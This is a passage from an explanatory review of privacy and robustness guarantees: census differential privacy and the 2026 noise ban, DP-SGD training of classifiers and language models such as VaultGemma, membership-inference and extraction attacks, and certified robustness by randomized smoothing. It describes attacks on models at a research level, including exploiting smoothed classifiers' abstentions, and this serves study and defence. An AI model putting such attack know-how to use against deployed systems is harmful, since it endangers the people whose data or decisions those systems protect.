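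That is still a great deal to learn about someone, though far less than a factor of 28 million suggests. Outside researchers Su, Su and Wang later tracked the privacy losses even more precisely in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (2024). They calculated that the Bureau could have cut the variance of its noise by 15% to 25%, depending on the geographic level, and kept almost the same protection.

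The third reply is experimental. Abowd and colleagues repeated their reconstruction attack on 2010 data that they had protected with the 2020 method, and reported that this method defended against the attack but more aggressive swapping, tuned to similar accuracy, did not. These experiments are the best evidence that the chosen settings protect people in practice, but Bureau staff and their collaborators designed both the defence and the attack, and a stronger attack might do better.

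### Figures published without noise

The Bureau publishes some figures exactly and calls them invariants. They are each state's total population and, for each block, the number of housing units and the number of occupied facilities of each type, such as prisons, nursing homes and student halls. The state totals decide how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives.

The budget doesn't cover these figures. The guarantee compares only datasets that agree on all of them, so it doesn't limit what the exact figures reveal. An attacker who knew how everyone else in Wyoming had answered could subtract them from the state total and learn whether the one remaining person was counted there. Differential privacy normally protects against this attacker, but nobody knows that much about 577,000 people. The block figures could matter more in principle. If the only shared facility on a block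 is a prison, anyone known to live in a shared facility there is a prisoner, though a passer-by could usually see that the building is a prison.

Invariants make it risky to compare methods by ε alone. In the second part of *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) proved that a form of swapping similar to the 2010 method also satisfies a version of differential privacy that exempts everything the swapping leaves unchanged. If the Bureau had used this swapping in 2020, it would have had a lower nominal privacy loss than with TopDown, but it would also have published many more figures exactly, outside the guarantee.

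### The case that the noise harms the data

Other critics think the Bureau added too much noise. *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021), by Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, tested the April 2021 demonstration data and found that the Bureau's method systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts. It concluded that the method would probably violate courts' current interpretation of the rule that districts must have equal populations.

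The corrections applied after the noise cause much of this bias. If a block has no Asian residents, noise can push the count above or below zero, but the algorithm removes the negative results and keeps the positive ones, so small groups gain people on average. Because the totals for larger areas are already fixed, other groups or blocks must lose people. The Bureau changed these corrections and allocated more of the privacy budget to race and ethnicity before the final release, so the size of the bias in the demonstration data does not apply to the published census.

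The same study found that the noise did not prevent accurate predictions of a person's race. These predictions combine surnames with the make-up of a neighbourhood, so, like the findings of a smoking study, they hardly depend on whether the person took part. Their accuracy therefore does not prove that the budget protects nobody.

The Bureau defended the noise by comparing it with the errors the census already makes by missing people or counting them twice. It estimated the resulting uncertainty in the 2010 census at about 960 people per county on average, while the April 2021 settings added an average error of five. For blocks, the figures were six and three. An added error of three people matters in a block of ten, so users of small-area data can reasonably object to it, but the objection is weak for counties. Desfontaines suggests that people were angry partly because the new errors were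 visible, whereas swapping had let researchers treat the counts as exact.

### The Florida lawsuit

In September 2025 America First Legal, a conservative legal group co-founded by Stephen Miller, President Trump's deputy chief of staff, sued over the 2020 census on behalf of Republican groups in Florida. It objected to differential privacy and to the Bureau's method of filling in residents missing from its count of dormitories, nursing homes and similar places. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026), the group wanted the Bureau to revise the 2020 figures and use neither method in the 2030 census.

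The plaintiffs said the methods had deprived Florida of seats in Congress. Differential privacy cannot have done so, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals. The Associated Press' *GOP effort to add House seats in Florida through census lawsuit* (2026) also notes that the decision to use the disputed methods dates from Trump's first term.

Three federal judges dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later, and the judges dismissed it on 7 July because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. According to Loyola Law School's case page, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the case was on appeal at the Supreme Court in late November 2026. The Department of Justice defends the dismissal in its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*,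 where it asks whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation, the method of filling in missing people, and whether they sued in time. Neither question mentions differential privacy, so the appeal may end without any ruling on it.

### The 2026 order against noise

By then the government had already abandoned the method. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred protection, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or merging areas. The agencies may withhold figures entirely, known as suppression, only as a last resort.

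The ban covers swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method either. Products already published, including the 2020 census, are unaffected. The order does not override other law, and the duty of confidentiality remains.

Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. The Bureau presents the order as a way to put accuracy first, but coarse figures also contain error. Rounding every county's population to the nearest 100 would change it by about 25 people on average, five times the error in the April 2021 demonstration.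 The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) reports that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concern about the ban.

Coarsening and suppression alone provide no finite ε, since they publish exact facts about groups. They can still protect people if the groups are large enough, but the 2010 experiment succeeded against tables that were already aggregated. With suppression, if the Bureau withholds one town's figure but publishes the county total and the figures for all the other towns, anyone can recover the missing number by subtraction, so the Bureau has to withhold other figures too. Abowd and colleagues tested suppression as an alternative for the 2020 census and found that even versions that only partly stopped reconstruction made the data useless for redistricting.

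The losses would fall mainly on small places. The Association of Public Data Users notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that even county data may be hard to publish. Abowd told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign the 2030 redistricting data completely, and that he was "pretty sure" most mapmakers would find the result unusable. In August, however, the Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any products (Hart 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*).

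The order's first effect was delay. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. The results came out at the end of October, six weeks late. In late November the Bureau's calendar still listed no date for the next set, normally due in December, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The head of the survey had left on 13 November, and some of the outlet's sources said she had clashed with political appointees over the order.

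The Bureau expects to finish changing the survey's methods by 2029. It plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the count. That census may also lack some of the most sensitive answers. Internal documents described in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* show that the Bureau plans to stop collecting race and ethnicity because a government could use the answers to target minorities.

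## Language models and classifiers trained with differential privacy

Census tables are sums, so the Bureau could add noise to each table once. A neural network, however, learns from its data in thousands of small steps, and each step can leak information about the people whose records it uses. To guarantee differential privacy for the finished model, developers have to protect every step and track the total privacy loss.

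### Private gradient descent

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each example in a batch, ordinary training computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. It then uses the average of these gradients to change the weights slightly, and repeats the process with another batch.

DP-SGD, the private method that Aerni and colleagues tested, adds two operations. It first clips each gradient, so that any gradient longer than a set length C shrinks to length C. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to each coordinate of the sum. For a batch of B examples with gradients $g_i$, the training step uses

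$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Clipping ensures that one example can shift the sum by at most C, however unusual it is. The noise hides a shift of that size, and a larger σ hides it better. Random batches also lower the privacy loss of each step if each example has only a small probability q of entering a batch, because an observer cannot tell whether a particular example took part in that step.

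A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps and δ. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, gives an example with a million training examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One pass through the data gives ε = 0.59, and 100 passes give 4.62, whereas adding up the ε of each pass would give 59. An older accounting method gives 1.2 and 4.95 for the same training.

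A published ε can also be too low. The usual proofs assume that batches are drawn at random, but many developers shuffle their data and work through it in order because this is faster. According to the guide, developers commonly train this way but inaccurately report the stronger bound that holds for random batches. Developers also train trial models on the private data to find good settings, which adds to the privacy loss. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in leaving this added loss out of its ε.

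### Why accuracy pushes ε up

Cyffers uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, to illustrate how privacy reduces accuracy. The best models without privacy label around 90% of test images correctly, while a private model with ε = 8 reached 39.2%. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) obtained the private result in *TAN Without a Burn* by training a network from scratch with δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. Earlier researchers had reached 32.4% at the same ε, and others only 6.2% at ε = 13.2. The noise accounts for only part of the gap to 90%, because the best models without privacy also use different networks and training.

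Sander and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for the ε of a training run with S steps, which works when σ is above about 2:

$$\varepsilon\approx\eta^2+2\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad \eta=\frac{q}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{S}{2}} .$$

Their best run had 18,000 steps, batches of 32,768 images and σ = 2.5. These values give q ≈ 0.026, η ≈ 0.97 and ε ≈ 8.2, close to the 8 from the full accounting. Reaching ε = 1 would require lowering η to about 0.13. With the same batch size and number of steps, σ would have to rise from 2.5 to about 18.5, and the added noise would obscure much more of what the network could learn. Adding data is a better remedy. Doubling the dataset halves q at the same batch size, and Sander and colleagues found that this halved ε while the model became more accurate.

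For simple tasks, a small ε no longer costs much. In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026), a network that reads handwritten digits came close to its non-private accuracy at ε = 0.5. Medical images remain harder. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) compares classifiers for chest X-rays that start from random weights with classifiers that start from weights already trained on ImageNet. On one of its five X-ray collections, the scores were as follows, where guessing would score about 50:

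| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.8 | 52.4 | 76.5 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 73.2 | 78.9 | 88.2 |

The private classifiers learned almost nothing when they started from random weights, even at ε ≤ 9. When they started from ImageNet-pretrained weights, they did better at ε ≤ 9 than a non-private classifier that started from random weights.

In this arrangement, ε covers only the X-rays, and the ImageNet photographs have no protection. Cyffers regards pretraining on public data as a way to game both accuracy and privacy figures, since the supposedly private data often overlap with the public data. If private records also appear in the public set, an accurate privacy accounting would have to include the pretraining. This objection is weak for X-rays, which hardly resemble ImageNet's photographs. It matters more for language models, because developers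 pretrain them on web text that may already contain copies of a person's private details.

Private language models lose factual knowledge in particular. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with 512 tokens (words or parts of words) as the privacy unit. They had the model write articles and used another model to check the claims. On AI topics too recent for GPT-J's original training data, 37.7% of its claims were correct after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so at ε = 8 the model had gained no measurable knowledge from the new articles.

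Differential privacy is supposed to stop a model from learning facts that appear in only one privacy unit. The private models made false claims in place of the facts they had failed to learn. Human graders compared the better articles with the sources and found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's claims at ε = 16.

### The convention that ε up to 10 is acceptable

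Given these costs, most developers do not aim for ε below 1. *How to DP-fy ML* describes ε ≤ 10 as a widely used but undocumented goal for private models. The threshold of 10 does not come from a theorem. At ε = 10, an attacker's odds that a person is in the data can grow by a factor of about 22,000, which would raise a probability of 50% to 99.995%. The bound is therefore practically vacuous for anyone whose presence in the data is sensitive.

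The convention seems to have grown out of practice. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, note that companies often deploy systems with ε of 7 or more, citing Google's RAPPOR and Apple among the examples. Developers can defend such values by arguing that real attackers know less than the theorem assumes, and that known attacks on models with ε of 8 or more mostly fail. These are reasons to expect a model to be safe, but they don't follow from its ε.

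A single threshold for ε also does not account for the privacy unit, which is the data that each guarantee covers. Apple's ε of 4 covered one submission from a phone, Sander and colleagues' ε of 8 covered one photograph, and the census budget covered everything on a person's record.

### VaultGemma and the privacy unit

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025) by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words.

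Google could reach such a small ε because it had so much text. Its 13 trillion tokens filled about 12.7 billion sequences, and each of the 100,000 training batches held about 518,000 sequences. The average sequence therefore entered only about four batches, whereas each photograph in Sander and colleagues' best run entered about 460. Google also drew its random batches the way its privacy proof assumes, which avoids the common mismatch the guide describes.

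Training with differential privacy still reduced the model's accuracy. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0 for GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. Google's team considers it as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

An ε of 2 limits what the model can reveal about one sequence. Ignoring δ, an attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% confident that it was. Sinha and McKenna (2025) put this more strongly in *VaultGemma*, the post announcing the model. They write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that if many sequences contain a fact, the model will generally be able to supply it.

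Google splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. It may also include a document up to seven times, and it counts each copy as a separate unit. To find the guarantee for a person whose data fill k sequences, one can replace those sequences one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets $D_0, D_1, \dots, D_k$. Applying the definition to the first two steps gives

$$P[A(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}P[A(D_2)\in S]+\delta\big)+\delta .$$

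The factor is now $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and the additive term has grown to $(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta$. After k steps, the person has a guarantee with a budget of kε and an additive term of

$$\delta_k=\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With VaultGemma's parameters, this gives:

| Sequences with the person's data | ε for the person | Additive term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
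| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 200 | about 10⁷⁶ |

A short document that Google included seven times has ε = 14, so an attacker's odds could grow by a factor of 1.2 million. Once the text fills 13 sequences, or about 10,000 words, the additive term exceeds 1 and this rule's guarantee is strictly vacuous. Someone who has written a blog for a few years could easily fill 100 sequences.

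These figures are worst cases, because the rule covers every possible algorithm. A direct analysis of VaultGemma's training run might give much lower numbers for a group of sequences, but Google's report contains no such analysis. The rule matters only for information spread over multiple sequences. If a blogger mentions an illness once, in a passage that appears in only one sequence, the guarantee for that passage is still ε = 2, but if the blog is about the illness, the guarantee gives the blogger almost no protection.

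Google states the unit of privacy openly in its technical documents, but its marketing is less precise. On its *VaultGemma* product page, Google DeepMind advertises "custom models that are private by design" and says that VaultGemma "helps ensure privacy compliance". If a hospital fine-tuned the model on patients' letters without adding noise, those patients would have no guarantee, because Google's ε covers only the text in Google's training data.

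Developers can instead make the person the unit of privacy. *How to DP-fy ML* describes a method that treats all of a user's data as a single contribution. In each round, the software picks some users and computes how each user's data would change the model. It clips each user's change to a maximum length C, sums the clipped changes, and adds noise to the sum. The resulting ε applies to a person regardless of how much they wrote. Google has used user-level protection for word-prediction models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, where a user's typing stays on the phone and the software can treat it as one contribution.

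Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level protection would be better where data map clearly to users. Web text has no such clear mapping, since a page may have several authors and describe people who never wrote any of it. Sequence-level protection is a reasonable compromise for such data, as long as nobody reads its ε as a limit on what the model can reveal about a person.

### How well attacks work

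The usual way to test a private model is membership inference, in which an attacker receives the model and an example and tries to work out whether the example was in the training data. A correct answer can be harmful. If everyone in a genetic dataset has a certain disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. Ignoring δ, the odds formula implies that an attacker who starts from even odds can be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.9% at ε = 7.

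Real attacks fall far short of the last figure. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 10,000 news articles and used a recent attack to tell these apart from 1,000 other articles. They measured the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training article higher than a random other article, which is 50% for guessing. Without differential privacy, the attack reached 97.8% on a model with all its weights fine-tuned. With DP-SGD, the AUC fell to about 58%, and lowering ε further made little difference.

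In a second experiment, Du and colleagues planted about 90 copies of a sentence containing a made-up secret code in a set of Wikipedia text, where they made up 0.25% of the training examples. Without privacy, the fully retrained model reproduced the code when given the start of the sentence. With DP-SGD, the code became much harder to extract, even at ε = 50. That ε protects each copy separately, so by the group privacy rule the budget for the secret itself was about 4,500. A budget that large provides no meaningful guarantee, but in this case the noise still interfered with memorisation.

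These tests covered only two models from the GPT-2 family. An AUC is also an average, and the absurd defence of Aerni and colleagues shows that an average can hide a few people with no protection at all. Du and colleagues suggest that current attacks may be too weak against privately trained models, since even the ε = 1 guarantee would allow more success than their attack achieved.

### Why the attacks fail

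Lowy and colleagues offer an explanation based on what the attacker knows. Instead of the worst-case attacker, who knows every other record, they consider one who has a list of 2n people and knows that the dataset contains a random half of them. This attacker has to consider all the possible datasets with and without the target, and the differences between the other members make the target's effect harder to detect. Lowy and colleagues define a second parameter for this attacker, which limits the attacker's success by the same formula as ε but can be much smaller.

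Lowy and colleagues calculated this parameter for two standard private algorithms on simulated data. In one case, where the data had extreme outliers, an algorithm with ε = 10 had a parameter of only 0.123, so the less knowledgeable attacker could be right at most 53% of the time. In another, an algorithm with ε ≈ 28.5 had a parameter of about 2.14. They call this a meaningful guarantee, but by their formula it allows the attacker to be right up to 89% of the time.

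The idea is plausible, but these calculations do not establish that it explains the failed attacks on language models. In both examples, the algorithm picks one item from a short list. The datasets have six records each, because computing time grows exponentially with the number of records. A second set of simulations uses 100 records, but only to estimate an average, and neither set involves a neural network.

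The assumption about the attacker may also fail. Much of a language model's training text is public, so an attacker can collect a good deal of it. An attacker's uncertainty can shrink as organisations release more information, so the second parameter does not add up over releases as ε does. Lowy and colleagues do not recommend this parameter as a replacement for differential privacy. They also prove that an algorithm can satisfy their condition with a parameter of 0.69 while having no finite ε.

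### Audits with worst-case data

An audit measures how much a training method can leak by giving the attacker every advantage. In the basic form, the auditor constructs an example that should be easy to detect, trains many models with it and many without it, and tries to tell the two groups apart. Differential privacy requires the rate of correct detections to be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. If the auditor detects the example in 60% of the models trained with it and wrongly reports it in 1% of those trained without it, the true ε must be at least ln 60, or about 4.1, ignoring statistical error and δ. The audit therefore gives a lower bound on ε, as Cyffers explains.

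Audit results depend heavily on the data. Auditors who construct a dataset to be as exposed as possible can measure values close to the proved ε, while ordinary data usually yield much lower values. Hu and colleagues list this contrast among the known reasons why one guarantee can mean different things in different settings. Some datasets have nearly the risk the theorem allows, so its bound is not merely a product of loose mathematics.

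Auditing a large privacy budget also requires training many models. An auditor who detects the example every time can use this basic method to show that ε is at least 8 only if there is at most one false alarm in about 3,000 models. An audit may therefore find little leakage because too few models were trained.

For a model with ε = 10, the theorem allows an attacker to be almost certain about a target, while an attack like Du and colleagues' does only slightly better than guessing. The theorem's upper limit and the attack's lower limit are close together when ε is small, but at ε = 10 the actual risk could lie almost anywhere between them, and a better attack could raise the lower limit.

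### Same ε, different memorisation

Hu and colleagues tested whether models with the same ε and δ behave alike. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on about 33,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and Llama-2 models on invented profiles of fictional authors. For each ε from 1 to 16, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), and adjusted the noise to keep the guarantee the same. They tried up to 60 combinations per setting and kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text.

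They then tested how well the models had memorized secrets from the data, such as phone numbers in the emails or the genre in which a fictional author writes. Some copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, trained with ε = 8 on a set of profiles enlarged fourfold by paraphrasing, gave the right genre more than 80% of the time. Others, trained with the same ε and δ, got hardly any of the genres right. The differences between copies grew with ε, model size and the amount of data.

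These results are consistent with the theorem. The guarantee covers one training example, but each author's genre appeared in at least four paraphrased examples, so the privacy budget for the genre was at least 32. Even a budget of 8 would have allowed an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of almost 3,000. The limit was so high that both the models that leaked and those that did not were within it.

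For a simple noisy count, a smaller ε always means more noise and less risk, but in DP-SGD, developers can reach the same ε through many combinations of batch size, steps and noise, and the resulting models do not all leak equally. Hu and colleagues conclude that ε cannot serve as a certificate for such models. A regulator might test one model with ε = 8 and find it acceptable, but another developer's model with the same or a smaller ε could memorise more.

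Developers competing on accuracy usually fix ε and then search for the settings that give the most accurate model. Hu and colleagues found that these accuracy gains often came with more memorisation. They propose selection rules that consider memorisation as well as accuracy, which developers can apply without changing ε.

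## Certified radii for image classifiers

A robustness certificate proves that no sufficiently small change to an image can change a classifier's answer. The certified radius is the size of the largest change the proof covers. The certificate applies the idea behind differential privacy to a single image. Lecuyer and colleagues, who trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet, borrowed their inequalities from differential privacy and called the method PixelDP.

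Developers want such proofs because an attacker can usually make an image classifier switch to a wrong answer by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. Many researchers have proposed defences without proofs, but stronger attacks later broke most of them, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

### Measuring a change to an image

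A computer stores a colour image as a list of d numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Image files use whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255. A change to the image is another list v of d numbers, which the attacker adds to the first. There are two common measures of its size:

$$\lVert v\rVert_2=\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_d^2},\qquad \lVert v\rVert_\infty=\max_i |v_i| .$$

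The ℓ2 norm of v, the vector of changes to an image, is its ordinary length and grows with every value that changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Radii in this section are ℓ2 lengths unless otherwise stated.

A classifier f has certified radius R at an image x if someone has proved that f(x + v) = f(x) for every v shorter than R. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a certified radius shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with at least a stated radius. The certified accuracy of the cat classifier is only the share of test images that show cats.

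### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with certificates by adding noise and taking a vote. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Make n copies of the image, and add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the copies through the original classifier and count its answers.
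3. From the winner's count, compute a lower confidence limit p on the share of votes it would get with unlimited copies. This limit is too high with probability at most α, the error allowance.
4. If p is above one half, return the winning class with the radius below. Otherwise, decline to certify.

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. A separate batch of 100 copies determines the candidate class beforehand, so that the same votes aren't used both to choose the class and to measure its lead. If σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and the candidate wins 99,000 of 100,000 votes, then p is about 98.9%, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.29, and the certified radius is about 1.15.

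The proof considers what happens to the vote when an attacker adds v. The cloud of noisy copies moves by v, but if v is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Among all classifiers that give the winner a share p at the original image, the worst one splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to v. For that classifier, the winner's share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

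which stays above one half as long as v is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because this worst classifier would change its answer just beyond it. A particular classifier may be far more robust. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose answer never changes, although the formula gives it a radius close to zero. A small certified radius is therefore no evidence that a successful attack exists.

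### How the number of copies caps the radius

The deployer's choice of σ and n fixes the largest possible radius before any image is classified. In the best case, all n copies get the same answer and the lower confidence limit is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, that limit is 99.993%, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. The cap is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 4.3σ with a million.

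Extra copies help so little that certifying a large radius requires more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius with 100,000 copies is 0.95, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero.

Processing the copies is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set this way would take more than 1,500 hours.

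To save time, a deployer can certify only during testing and answer requests with a vote of 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds. The smaller vote abstains when the result is close, as it did on 12% of ImageNet pictures in one test. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a change within the certified radius that brings the winner's share down to just over one half. The certificate still holds for the ideal vote with unlimited copies, but the running system often returns no answer.

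### What the error allowance means for a million certificates

With α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance, over the random noise, of overstating the radius within which the classifier is robust. If a deployer issues a million certificates, up to 1,000 may be wrong on average. A wrong certificate does little harm by itself, since the classifier's answer may still be correct and the image may never be attacked. But the deployer cannot claim that all million certificates are correct.

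Setting α = 10⁻⁹ for each certificate keeps the chance that any of the million is wrong to at most 0.001. With 100,000 noisy copies, this lowers the cap on the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended only slightly on α, so a deployer who issues many certificates has little justification for keeping the research default.

Some tasks require a certificate for every pixel. A driving system, for example, may have to label each pixel as road, car or pedestrian, and a 1,024 × 1,024 image has 1,048,576 pixels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier smoothing method that controls the chance of even one wrong certificate in the whole image and abstains on pixels where the vote is too close.

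The wording of an error allowance matters as much as its size. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, so that certification takes one run instead of thousands. They then measure the predictor's errors on held-out images and subtract a safety margin. In their tests, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. But their error allowance applies to an image drawn at random from the same source as the held-out set. Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a wrong certificate to 0.1% for every image, whereas the predictor could give a small share of images wrong certificates every time, and an attacker could deliberately choose those images.

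### What a radius of 0.5 covers

ImageNet classifiers typically receive images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount t, the length of the change is t√150,528, or about 388t. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows t = 0.0013, about a third of one grey level. An ordinary image file could not store this change because it records only whole levels.

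A uniform brightness shift of 10 levels (t = 10/255) has a length of about 15, thirty times the radius. The certificate therefore does not cover it, even though few people would notice the shift and it would not change what the picture shows.

Within the same radius, an attacker can change each value more by changing fewer values. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of 127 levels to a single value, about 7 levels to every value in a 10 × 10 patch, or one level to 16,000 values, about 11% of the image.

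CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels and only 3,072 values, so the same radius allows a larger change to every value at once than it does in larger images. Researchers often write CIFAR-10 radii as fractions of 255. For example, a radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 levels if the others stay the same.

| Image size | Radius | Even change to every value, in grey levels | Length of a 10-level brightness shift, in radii |
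|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.09 | 108 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 30 |
| 224 × 224 | 1 | 0.66 | 15 |
| 224 × 224 | 2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| 32 × 32 | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65 | 15 |
| 32 × 32 | 72/255 (0.28) | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| 32 × 32 | 108/255 (0.42) | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

None of these radii covers a 10-level brightness shift, though the classifiers may still handle one. Cohen and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 to reach a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet. That noise has a typical length of 97, and the classifier usually recognised the noisy copies. The certified radius is far smaller because the guarantee has to hold for every direction of change, including the one an attacker would pick.

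### Networks that certify themselves

The main alternative to smoothing gives certificates with no error allowance. It relies on a network's Lipschitz constant L, a number such that changing the input by a length r changes the list of output scores by at most Lr. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin m, its lead can shrink by at most √2·Lr, so the answer cannot change within a radius of

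$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Once L is known, this certificate takes very little computation, because a single run of the network gives m. Finding a useful L is harder. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. If each of 50 layers could double the length of a change, the product would be about 10¹⁵, and the certified radius would be too small to matter even if the network were robust.

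Researchers avoid this by building networks whose layers all have a constant of 1. One such design, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), restricts the main layers to operations such as rotations, which preserve lengths exactly. Its largest network has two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Published certified accuracies have risen considerably, but they remain low at radii of 1 or more. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) in brackets. The first column of results comes from Cohen and colleagues, and the second from comparisons in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025).

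| Images and radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing, 2025 tests | LipNeXt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 36/255 | | | 41.2 (57.0) |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49 (67) | 64.4 (74.4) | |
| ImageNet, 1 | 37 (57) | 52.4 (74.4) | 22.4 (41.0) |
| ImageNet, 2 | 19 (44) | 25.2 (75.0) | |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | | | 81.7 (92.7) |
| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | | | 68.6 (92.7) |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | | | 55.8 (92.7) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43 (66) | 57.0 (86.6) | |
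| CIFAR-10, 1 | 22 (66) | 28.6 (73.5) | |

Most of the 2025 figures come from a method that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues introduced in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). The method uses an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues had already reported 71% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, so the 2025 figures are not absolute records.

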